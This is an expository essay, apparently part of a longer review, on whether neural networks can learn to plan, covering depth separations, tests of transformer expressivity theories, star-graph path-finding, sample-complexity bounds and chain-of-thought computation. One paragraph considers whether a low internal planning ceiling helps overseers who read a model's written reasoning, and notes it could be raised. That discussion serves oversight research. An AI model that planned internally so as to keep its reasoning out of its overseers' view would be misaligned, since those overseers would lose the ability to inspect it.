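The result assumes the exact gradient averaged over all inputs, a standard random start, and smooth activation functions, which exclude ReLUs. It does not cover training on small batches of examples and could not easily be extended to it, since Abbe and Sandon showed that training on one example at a time can simulate any efficient learning algorithm if the starting weights are suitable. It also describes what happens as n grows, so it does not explain the failed runs of Dong and colleagues, which were on a different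 problem with a horizon of 10.

If the result carries over to ordinary training, however, it considerably weakens the argument from long horizons to planners. A shallow network cannot act well on the digit problem, and for the same reason a deep network could not learn to act well on it by gradient descent. The argument depends on there being problems that are too hard for shallow networks but still learnable by deep ones.

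### A separation that survives training

Such problems exist, but the known example is modest. The theorem by Malach and colleagues requires only a weak approximation, which Eldan and Shamir's function seems to allow, so the theorem does not rule out learning that function. When Malach and colleagues wrote, it was an open question whether deep networks could learn it to high accuracy.

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, describe the sawtooth separation as "too strong" to explain the success of deep networks, and prove a weaker one. Their target function is 1 inside a ball of radius between 1 and 2 around the origin, and 0 outside it. They compare two networks that each have one hidden layer, but the stronger one also clips its output to the range from 0 to 1. The hidden units can approximate a quantity that falls smoothly with distance from the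 centre, and the clip can turn this into a sharp edge.

For some distribution of inputs in d dimensions, any algorithm that returns the weaker network must run for time exponential in d to get its average squared error below c/d⁴, where c is a constant. Gradient descent on the stronger network can reach any desired error with a network size, number of examples and running time that grow only polynomially in d and the inverse error. The gap is larger for a second distribution, where ordinary gradient descent on the weaker network does not efficiently get below a constant error.

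Safran and Lee believed this was the first proof that an advantage in approximation carries over to training. It falls far short of showing that a network can learn to look ahead. The hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, so training in effect adjusts a single unit on top of it. The extra depth is one clipping operation, and the target involves no sequence of decisions. The result refutes the claim that depth separations never matter for learning, but it gives no reason to think that the benefit grows with the horizon.

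### Counting weights instead of units

All these separations, except part of Safran and Lee's, concern the number of units a network needs. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, measure a network by the size of its weights instead. They multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output, then add up the products for all paths. They assign each function the smallest total with which a ReLU network can represent or closely approximate it, however many units that takes. For functions of one input, they prove that a network with a single hidden layer can do anything a deeper network can with at most twice the total.

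The deep network's advantage on the sawtooth then disappears. With ten tents, the graph has 1,023 kinks, and the slope changes by 2,048 at each, for a total of about 2.1 million. By this measure, a network with one hidden layer must score at least that total, and a deeper network at least half of it. The deep network has few units, but it produces the teeth by repeatedly amplifying small differences. If each tent is only half as high, applying it repeatedly gives the same low tent and no new teeth. Telgarsky had already noted in 2015 that analysing networks by their slopes can erase the benefits of depth.

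Which measure is more relevant depends on what training favours. Weight decay, the usual penalty on weights, adds up their squares, and this sum increases little when amplification is repeated across layers. Doubling every weight in a 20-layer ReLU network without offsets multiplies the sum of squares by four and the output by about a million. According to Nakhleh and Nowak, Parkinson and others showed in 2024 that several depth separations still hold when networks are compared by the sum of squares. The 2026 result shows that the advantage of depth on functions like sawtooths comes from amplification, which a count of units does not measure. It does not prove that training avoids sawtooths, since weight decay penalises repeated amplification so little.

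An agent only has to pick the higher of two scores, so it could try to avoid the cost by using very small teeth. In the digit problem with H = 10, the policy needs eleven tents. If the cost may not exceed 1, the teeth can be at most about one four-millionth high, and an error of that size in either score is enough to make the agent choose the wrong action.

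## Do trained transformers behave as expressivity theory predicts?

The depth separations concern functions that mathematicians built to be difficult. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, by Awni Altabaa, Tobias Schnabel and Kiran Tomlinson, examines how well expressivity theory predicts ordinary training. It takes seven theories of what transformers can do, works out what each implies for 19 tasks, and tests real transformers on those tasks.

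### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Each of the first six theories replaces the transformer with something simpler, and a task is "easy" if the simpler thing can solve it at every input length.

- **Star-free.** Each attention head looks at exactly one earlier token. Such a network can recognise the order of events but cannot count in cycles.
- **AC⁰.** Heads again look at one token each, but in either direction. The corresponding circuits have constant depth and no threshold gates.
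- **TC⁰.** This is the class of constant-depth circuits with threshold gates.
- **C-RASP.** This is a small programming language whose programs translate directly into transformers. Information moves between tokens only by counting how many tokens so far have some property.
- **MPC** (massively parallel computation). Tokens are machines that exchange a limited amount of data in rounds.
- **BAPO** (bounded attention prefix oracles). Only a limited amount of information can pass from the first part of the input to the rest.

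The seventh is Hahn and Rofin's theory of sensitivity, which applies to just nine of the tasks.

In the main experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on inputs of one size at a time, from 8 to 256, with between 256 and 65,536 training examples and five runs per setting. They rescaled each accuracy a to (a − b)/(1 − b), where b is the accuracy of the best constant answer, so that chance becomes 0. They counted a task as easy if at least one run reached 90% on this scale at size 256, which means 95% accuracy for a balanced yes-or-no question.

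A second experiment trained networks on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. It used 27 combinations of network size and method of marking positions, and one successful run was enough. A third experiment tested five pretrained language models, including GPT-5, on sizes up to 128. These models answered without writing out any reasoning.

| Theory | Tasks predicted easy | Matches, same size | Matches, longer inputs | Matches, language models |
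|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 8 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 7 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | 0 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

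The last row is not one of the seven theories. It gives the score of someone who ignores the theories and calls every task hard. In the main experiment that person beats TC⁰ by one task, and for language models beats all seven theories. (The paper describes star-free as the theory with the fewest "easy" predictions, but by its own table C-RASP has one fewer.)

### Why "hard" was the safer prediction

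Across all seven theories, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions (85%) matched the main experiment, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones (57%). Part of the gap arises because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out hard, so random guesses of "hard" would be right about 58% of the time and random guesses of "easy" about 42%. Both kinds of prediction did better than random guessing.

The rest of the gap is expected, since training can only find weights that exist and may miss even those. An "easy" prediction based on TC⁰ is weaker still. Threshold circuits can simulate transformers, but transformers probably cannot simulate every such circuit, so "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task out.

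A correct prediction that a task is hard can also be right for the wrong reason. Parity is hard under star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP because none of them can express counting in cycles on inputs of unlimited length. But the transformers failed at eight bits, where there are only 256 possible strings. In the largest runs the network saw each string about 2,000 times, yet its accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%. A lookup table with 256 entries would solve the task, so expressivity cannot explain this failure. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real mechanism. That is plausible, although Hahn and Rofin's theorems are about very long inputs and do not strictly cover eight bits either. All runs used the same learning rate and 2,048 training steps, and the transformers might have done better with other settings.

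Five of C-RASP's 16 matches are "hard" predictions that follow from its assumption that attention cannot pick out a token by its content. But the transformers learned to look up the symbol at a given position, at every size, which contradicts that assumption. They also learned 1-hop induction, which means finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and returning the symbol right after it. When the task chained these hops, the networks learned two hops only on strings of eight symbols and never learned three. Sensitivity does not apply to these two tasks, and every other theory except C-RASP classes both as easy. Following a route requires something close to a chain of lookups, each depending on the last, so this result weakens the case for inferring planning ability from expressivity.

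An "easy" grade can also overstate how reliably training succeeds. For the parity of two or three hidden bits, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size from 64 upwards, which was enough for the task to be graded "easy".

### Reachability on eight nodes

Reachability is the task in the suite closest to planning. Each input listed the edges of a random directed graph with as many edges as nodes, followed by two nodes, and the network had to decide whether a path led from one to the other. A second version ignored the directions of the edges. All six theories that apply imply that both versions are hard, though some do so only if standard conjectures hold. The transformers failed even on graphs with eight nodes.

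The theories' bounds concern graphs of unlimited size, so this result may support them less than it appears to. A shortest path through eight nodes has at most seven steps, and two layers can handle distances up to nine in the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed. However, that network receives the graph as a table of connections, while this one had to read a list of edges.

A simpler task in the same suite suggests what went wrong. In "edge existence", the network only has to check whether a given edge is in the list, and it also failed at that. Altabaa and colleagues then moved the question to the front and labelled every edge in the list by whether it matched the given edge, instead of labelling only the final answer. With these changes, networks of the same kind solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. At sizes up to 32, this took only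 4,096 training examples.

A network that cannot detect a single edge cannot find a path made of several, so the networks trained on reachability may have failed before they could search for a path. The obvious next experiment is to train on reachability with denser labels, but the paper does not include it. Until someone runs it, a failure of learning seems the better explanation, and the two reachability tasks should not count as evidence for the bounds. Without them, the TC⁰ predictions match the results on 8 of 17 tasks, and none of those 8 is a task predicted to be hard.

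The language models also failed at reachability when they had to answer immediately. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved reachability for graphs of up to 128 nodes. It also solved most of the other tasks, but not addition, bracket matching, or one task that combines three lookups.

### Star graphs and a shortcut in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, studied path-finding on a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length lead away from a central node. The network receives the edges in random order, along with the centre and the end of one branch, and has to write out the path from the centre to that end.

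Suppose the branches are 7 → 3 → 9 and 7 → 5 → 2, and the goal is 2. Only the first step requires a decision, since 5 leads only to 2. A solver searching forwards from 7 would have to explore both branches, while one searching backwards from 2 would have only one path to follow.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, on 200,000 such graphs. The networks fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about as often as if they had picked a branch at random, so their accuracy fell in inverse proportion to the number of branches.

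Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation starts with training, where the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own predictions. In the example, it can predict 2 by following the only edge out of 5. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. To test the explanation, they gave trained networks a random first step, and nearly all of them followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

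Once a network has learned the cheat, only the first step still provides a training signal, and that signal is all-or-nothing. The network must find a chain of operations, one for each step back from the goal, and a chain with even one wrong operation does no better than guessing. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 possible chains works.

The results of two changes to the training supported this account. Networks trained to write the path backwards from the goal learned the task. When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct earlier tokens, which made the cheat impossible, some networks learned the forward task on the easier graphs. In most cases, though, the networks could no longer fit even the training data.

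Later work changed the training objective more successfully. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks to predict several future tokens at once. On stars with two branches, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used, while predicting one extra token gave 100% with half a million examples. Both kinds of network produced one token at a time at test time, so the difference came from training. In a small version of the network, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the edge leading to it.

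Huang and colleagues also doubt that the cheat is the whole explanation. They built a tree that forks at every node, so knowing the previous step doesn't help. Ordinary training then began to work and improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On logic puzzles that require finding values to satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when networks learned to predict seven tokens ahead. On an arithmetic puzzle the gain was much smaller, from 60.3% to 64.9%.

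Networks that do not write from left to right can avoid the problem. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) describes models that fill in hidden tokens in any order and can reach near-perfect accuracy on stars with five branches. Some runs succeeded while others stalled, depending on whether the model happened to learn the backward route.

### Learning to search from the right examples

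*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) kept the objective simple and changed the data. Its networks received a directed graph without cycles, a start node and a goal node, and had to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The networks were tiny, with six layers and only 16 numbers per layer for each token, but they trained on 883 million examples, about 13,000 times as many as in the largest runs of Altabaa and colleagues.

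Random graphs made poor training data. In most of them the goal is a step or two away, and simple heuristics often find it. A network trained on them had low accuracy when it had to look five steps ahead, although its training data contained some such cases. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs in which every distance up to 20 was equally common and the heuristics did not help. A network trained on these was almost perfect on all their test sets. When they limited the training distances to 12, the network also succeeded at distances of 13 and 14, but not beyond.

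They then traced the computation inside the successful networks. For each node, the network keeps a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap, which can double the distance covered. This procedure closely resembles the path doubling described earlier, and it explained the network's computation on almost all the examples they examined. So gradient descent can find a search procedure of the kind that expressivity proofs construct, even when training gives no hint about the method.

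But Saparov and colleagues also found real limits. With eight layers and 236 million examples, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not learn the task more reliably. Letting the network write out its search step by step made the task easier, but it still struggled on larger graphs. The researchers conclude that future transformers will not solve search with standard training. Their networks were too small to support that conclusion, as they partly concede when they add that much larger ones might behave differently. GPT-5's success at reachability with written reasoning also counts against extending the conclusion to large language models.

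Ye and colleagues found a case in which less varied data helped. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes to identify which nodes were connected by a path. The transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, even though no two nodes in a chain are more than nine steps apart. The transformers had learned to guess from how many edges each node had. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports a similar split, with near-perfect results on grids and poor generalisation on separate chains.

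Ye and colleagues concluded that the networks failed because some training graphs had distances beyond the networks' capacity. On those graphs the correct algorithm gives wrong answers, so gradient descent strengthens the guess based on connections. When they removed such graphs from the data, the networks learned the algorithm. Here an expressivity theorem helped predict training because it gave an exact limit for a particular network. A bound on how the limit grows would not have been enough to identify which graphs to remove.

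### How long a plan training can find

The star-graph results seem to conflict with those of Saparov and colleagues, and Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) try to reconcile them in *The Depth Ceiling*. Their networks could not use the Clever Hans cheat because they had to name only the first node of the correct branch. Each network trained on branches of a single length, so it could not learn short paths first and extend the method to longer ones, as networks trained on mixed distances can.

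Under these conditions, a small eight-layer transformer learned to plan three steps but failed at four, and adding layers or attention heads did not help. This fits the earlier failures, since the shortest branches in those experiments had four steps. It also suggests that removing the cheat is not enough, and that the lack of feedback on intermediate steps is the greater obstacle.

Much larger models did only slightly better. After further training on the task, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could only prompt with examples, reached seven steps with its reasoning switched off. The test was lenient because a model passed at a given length if it clearly beat chance for at least one number of branches.

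Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but models trained on five steps could then handle up to eight. Weights that work at eight steps therefore exist, though training reached them only through an easier problem. Xu and colleagues got a similar result with the small transformer. They taught it to write out the path backwards, then gradually removed the written steps, after which it could plan six steps internally on stars with two branches. Large models that wrote out the backward path learned to solve twenty-step problems in only 20 training updates.

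Xu and colleagues think the ceiling helps overseers who read a model's written reasoning, because a model that cannot plan far internally has to write its plans down. Their own results make this less reassuring, because a developer could raise the ceiling by training on a mixture of lengths or by gradually removing the written steps.

The three-step ceiling is also far below what the architecture allows. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can carry out a form of depth-first search that looks 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is 33 steps for eight layers. The two tasks are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the architecture probably does not explain so large a gap. The paper also proves that gradient descent can teach a two-layer transformer to carry out depth-first search on unseen graphs, given suitably chosen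 training data.

### An architecture chosen for what it can express

Expressivity can still be a useful guide. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to choose an architecture. Transformers are poor at state tracking, or keeping something up to date through a long series of changes. Recurrent networks are good at it, but their fixed amount of memory makes it hard for them to recall details from a long text. Merrill and colleagues prove that a network with both kinds of layer can solve problems that neither kind can solve alone, including some about running computer code.

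Their recurrent layers keep a table of numbers, S, and update it at every token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are vectors computed from the token, kₜ has length 1, I is the identity matrix, and αₜ and βₜ lie between 0 and 1. The update multiplies whatever S stores in the direction of kₜ by αₜ(1 − 2βₜ), which can be negative. An earlier version of the layer used βₜ instead of 2βₜ, so this multiplier was always positive and could only shrink the stored number. Using 2βₜ lets the layer flip a sign each time it reads a 1, so the sign gives the parity of the string so far, which is very hard for a transformer to learn to track.

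Merrill and colleagues trained a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters, in which three of every four layers were of this kind, and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size, trained in nearly the same way. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. On a test with inputs of about 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both were adapted to long texts by the same method. With a different method, the hybrid scored 85.0.

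This is good evidence that reasoning about expressivity can lead to a better network. It is less clear that greater expressivity caused the improvement, because most MMLU questions have nothing to do with state tracking. Merrill and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a more expressive architecture should learn more efficiently even on unrelated tasks. But the new layers also replaced attention layers limited to a window of recent tokens, and that change may have helped for reasons other than expressivity. The code results are another reason for caution. Code is one of the areas where hybrids have a theoretical advantage, yet the hybrid scored 17.1 against 19.6 for Olmo 3 after the main phase of training, and led by less than a point after the next phase.

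## How many examples does it take to learn to plan?

Saparov and colleagues used 883 million examples to train a network that learned to search graphs. Whether that is a lot depends on what else the network could have learned from them. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The error is the chance of a wrong answer on a new example from the same source as the training data, and δ is the allowed probability that an unlucky training set leads to a larger error.

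### The bound for a finite class

Suppose the right function belongs to a finite class H, and the learner returns any member of H that fits all m training examples. A member with an error above ε gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). H has |H| members, so the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

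m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) proves a more general version that also covers learners given intermediate steps. The bound holds for any distribution of examples and does not account for how long the learner takes to find a function that fits.

In the 10 by 10 maze from earlier, the task is to name the best next move, with ties broken in a fixed order. If the walls never change, there are 10,000 pairs of position and goal, so the class of all lookup tables has 4¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ members. With ε and δ both set to 0.01, the bound is about 1.4 million examples, which is enough even for the worst-case distribution of questions. If all pairs are equally likely, the learner has seen all but 1% of the table after about 46,000 examples.

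If the walls vary, a table has roughly 3 × 10³³ entries, and the bound rises to about 4 × 10³⁵ examples. But a program that finds shortest paths by spreading out from the starting point fits into 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits. There are only 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, so a learner that considers only these programs needs about 278,000 examples. The two numbers for the same task differ by a factor of more than 10³⁰ because the learners start from different classes.

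A learner can get the smaller number without excluding the tables. It can give each function h a weight p(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and return the function with the largest weight among those that fit the examples. The same proof then works with ln(1/p(f)) in place of ln |H|, where f is the right function. A learner that gives the maze program a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ needs 278,000 examples even if every table is also in its class. So an architecture does not need more data just because it can represent more functions. The amount of data needed depends on how strongly the learner favours the right function over the others, which expressivity theorems do not cover.

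### No free lunch

A learner can generalise only if it favours some functions over others. Suppose two yes-or-no questions remain unseen after training, so there are four possible answer keys. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both questions right under one key, one right under two keys, and neither right under the fourth. Its average is one out of two, which is chance. With four possible moves per maze, every learner averages 25% on unseen mazes if all tables are equally likely. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, and they apply in full to the panel of randomly wired switches in the background section.

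The theorems constrain learning only if every table is equally likely. Almost all tables are noise, in which blocking a far corner of the maze might reverse the best move at the start. A short program can produce the table of shortest paths, so a learner that favours short programs does well on it, but does worse on tables that nobody wants to learn. Guerzhoy (2024) says in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that no model is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem, but a good model exists for any particular computable function. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, whose built-in preferences, called inductive biases, are thought to suit natural images.

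### From a small network to a sample bound

If a small network solves a task, a larger one can contain a copy of it. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) use this fact to turn an expressivity result into a bound on the number of training examples needed. They start with programs in C-RASP, which translate directly into transformers. A program with v variables becomes a "teacher" transformer that stores about 2v numbers per token, a quantity called its width. They then ask how often a wider "student" with random weights would compute the same function.

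The student needs the teacher's weights in one corner of each layer, and zeros wherever its other channels could interfere with that corner. The remaining weights can take any value. If each weight has Q possible values and M of them have to be right, a random student works with probability at least Q⁻ᴹ. This probability takes the place of p(f) above, and the bound becomes

N ≥ (M ln Q + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε.

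For a fixed program, M grows in proportion to Ld, where L is the number of layers and d is the student's width. Counting all the student's weights would give Ld² instead.

The paper's example is a program with seven operations and nine variables that checks whether brackets match. If the student has seven layers, a width of 1,000 and 256 possible values per weight, about 650,000 of its 42 million weights have to be right, ignoring a small constant in the teacher's width. With ε and δ at 0.01, the bound is about 360 million examples, compared with 23 billion from counting every weight. That is a large improvement, but 360 million is still an enormous number of examples for a task that transformers learn easily.

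The learner in the theorem is also far from a real one. It keeps drawing all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. For this student, the guarantee allows up to about 10^1,560,000 draws. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues chose this procedure because earlier work suggests that good solutions generalise mainly because they fill a large volume of weight space, whatever method finds them. Parity is a reason not to rely on this too much. A small network computes it, so guess-and-check could learn it from a moderate number of examples, yet gradient descent fails to learn it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call their bounds "preliminary" and report no experiments.

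The general theorem does not depend on C-RASP, so a compact hand-built transformer that solved mazes up to some size would give a bound on the number of examples needed to learn to solve those mazes. The bound would apply to a learner that can search through an astronomical number of networks.

### Learning from rewards alone

So far a teacher has supplied the right move for every example. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and sees only the rewards, so even a very simple solution can take exponentially long to find. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves this with a binary tree. In a tree with 30 levels, the agent turns left or right 29 times and ends at one of about 537 million leaves. One leaf has a reward of 1 and the others have none.

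The best policy can be described in 29 bits, one direction per level. With labelled moves, the finite-class bound gives about 2,500 examples, and a single demonstration shows every turn. But an agent that learns from rewards gets zero reward until it reaches the right leaf, and it needs about 480 million attempts to have a 90% chance of finding that leaf.

The lower bound holds even if the agent knows exactly where each turn leads, because a planner cannot compare routes whose rewards it has never seen.

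Du and colleagues prove similar bounds for agents that estimate values. They describe each state by d numerical features and assume that a weighted sum of these features predicts the value of every action almost exactly. In a tree with H levels, an error of order √(H/d) is enough to make the number of attempts grow exponentially with H. The construction gives each state a random direction in d-dimensional space. Random directions are nearly perpendicular, so weights that point towards the rewarded state predict about 1 for it and about 0 for the others. Because the features can express the values wherever the reward is, they don't help the agent find it. Any argument from universal approximation to efficient learning has to account for this result, since approximation theorems also guarantee a small error rather than a perfect fit.

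Several assumptions remove the exponential cost:

- The features predict the best values exactly, and the environment has no randomness.
- The agent can begin in states that a good policy tends to visit. In the tree, an agent that starts one turn from the reward can learn the last turn first and work backwards.
- The agent sees an expert act. If the features can express the expert's policy, simple imitation needs only polynomially many examples.

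More informative rewards would also help. If the agent received a reward after each correct turn, it would need at most 30 attempts, since each failure would let it correct one turn. The result counts against the idea that an agent will discover a long plan from a single reward at the end merely because its network can represent the plan. It gives little reason to think that planning is hard to learn from demonstrations.

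### Showing the steps

A demonstration shows the steps as well as the outcome, and so does a written solution. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule that reads a text and adds one token. The rule is applied T times, and the last token is the answer. The paper compares learners that see only questions and answers with learners that also see the tokens in between.

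For a finite class of rules, the bound on the number of examples is the same whether the learner sees only the answers or also the steps. Each rule produces one function from questions to answers however many times, T, it is repeated, so the bound does not depend on T. The two cases differ when the class is measured by its VC dimension, D, which is the largest number of inputs to which its rules can give every combination of yes-or-no answers. With answers only, the number of examples needed can grow as D × T. For some class with D = 10 and T = 1,000, any learner given fewer than 5,000 examples will, for some rule, have an error of at least 25% in at least 80% of training sets. With the steps visible, the number grows only as D log T.

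This is because a worked solution of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 examples of the same rule. If a different rule applied at each step, the learner would have to learn 1,000 rules, and the number of worked solutions needed would again grow linearly with T, even with the steps visible. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a later proof that removes T from the bound but has a larger factor for the complexity of the rule.

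Joshi and colleagues also find that full solutions can reduce the computation needed for learning. If a rule that fits given next tokens is easy to find, learning from full solutions is easy too. Learning from answers alone may still be intractable, because the learner has to guess the missing steps.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty show that training on the steps can reduce the number of examples needed for finite classes as well. Their bound replaces ε with a quantity they call the chain-of-thought (CoT) information. Each candidate whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has some probability of matching both the correct answer and the correct steps on a random input. The CoT information is −ln of the largest such probability. If every maze program that gives wrong answers more than 1% of the time also writes different steps on at least half of all mazes, the CoT information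 is at least ln 2, or 0.69, and the bound falls from 278,000 examples to about 4,000.

The number of examples saved depends on the steps. Steps unrelated to the answer save none, while steps that spelled out the whole program would make one example enough. Steps can also do harm if no candidate can reproduce them. Even if one candidate gives correct answers, a learner that tries to match both steps and answers may then rank it no higher than the others.

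Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks failed on new star graphs even though their training data included every step. This does not contradict the theorems, because a full-sized transformer can represent so many functions that it can take far more examples before every function that fits the training data also works well on new graphs.

### A proof that learning human-like AI is intractable

Theorems about hard learning problems can also seem to prove far more than they do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that no practical method of machine learning can produce human-like AI. They imagine an engineer who can draw perfect samples of situations and human behaviour from a distribution 𝒟. The engineer may use any learning method to find a program of at most K bits, and the program need only behave like a human slightly more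 often than chance would.

The proof uses a different problem, in which someone receives strings of bits with yes-or-no labels and must tell which of two cases holds. They are promised that either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable. But if the engineer had a fast learning method, one could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if repeated attempts failed, one could conclude the second. So the engineer has no fast method, given standard conjectures. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that fail to capture human behaviour even approximately.

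Guerzhoy replies that 𝒟 changes meaning during the argument. It begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof gives the learning method arbitrary labelled strings. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on arbitrary strings, so the theorem rules out only methods that work on every distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are not learnable. Guerzhoy adds that one could replace human-like AI in the proof with recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, and "prove" that this is intractable too, although neural networks learned to do it years ago.

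The substitution shows that nothing in the proof depends on human behaviour. That is enough to defeat the conclusion, even if a defender answers that success with images of one size does not refute a claim about how difficulty grows with size. If we substituted the best moves in a maze instead, the proof would seem to show that no network can learn to plan.

The proof also concerns computing time much more than data. When a perfect program of k bits exists, the finite-class bound shows that about 0.69k/ε examples, plus a small term for δ, are enough to identify a good program, so the difficulty is in the computation needed to find it.

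One repair Guerzhoy considers is to argue that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as anything. But people use pen and paper for long calculations, and data that include the intermediate steps may make the problem easier. Leaving those steps out can make the problem unnatural, like predicting someone's encrypted messages without the key. Guerzhoy does not rule out that some repair could work.

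Guerzhoy (2026) later surveyed such arguments in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* and found that a surprising number reduce to claims about learnability, including some that appear to be about what networks can represent. This is to be expected if universal approximation has already settled most questions about representation.

### Low error without search

We can rule out memorisation by counting training examples. If a network trains on a million random mazes with varying walls and then solves new ones, it cannot be looking up stored answers, because it saw almost none of the new mazes in training. This argument works even for a network large enough to store an answer for every possible maze, so it is stronger than the earlier argument from the number of weights.

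This does not show that the network searches, because sample bounds limit how often a policy is wrong, and policies that work in different ways can be wrong equally often. Suppose only one maze in 200 requires a detour away from the goal, and a simple rule for heading towards the goal handles all the others. The rule's error is 0.5%, which satisfies a bound with ε = 0.01 even though the rule fails on every maze that requires looking ahead. Lowering ε to 0.001 would exclude the rule, but would raise the bound for 500-byte programs from 278,000 examples to about 2.8 million.

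Changing the mix of examples reduces the number needed. If half the mazes required a detour, the same rule would be wrong half the time, and a few dozen examples would almost certainly expose it. Saparov and colleagues did something similar with their training graphs. Even then, a program that searches would give the same answers on every example as one that uses some other exact method, so the researchers had to trace the computation inside the network to find out which it had learned.

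## Do limits on one forward pass bind systems that run for many steps?

A language model usually runs more than once before it answers. It writes a token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text, so a long chain of thought can involve thousands of forward passes. Writing out steps can make a rule easier to learn, and it also changes what the network can compute. Arguments that infer the limits of AI agents from the limits of one pass tend to leave out the second effect.

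### Writing as memory

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, explain the difference by how many layers information can pass through. Within one pass, each layer reads only from the layer below, so a network with L layers can process a piece of information at most L times. A written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom for the next pass to use. After T tokens, the computation can be about T × L layers deep, with no new weights.

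In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) use the tokens a transformer generates to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction its head moved in one step. The transformer does not keep a copy of the tape, so before each step it has to work out which symbol is under the head.

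Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote B, so it now reads B. Attention can add up the moves and then find the most recent earlier token for that cell.

Attention computes averages instead of sums, so after i tokens, cell x appears as x/i, and the same cell looks different at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal get around this by forming the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scaling it to length 1, which cancels i. The inner product of two such lists is exactly 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 otherwise. For cells 1 and 2 it is about 0.95. For cells 1,000 and 1,001 it is only 5 × 10⁻¹³ less than 1, so 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to 1. The theorem therefore assumes that the number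 of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It also assumes an idealised attention that ignores everything except the best matches.

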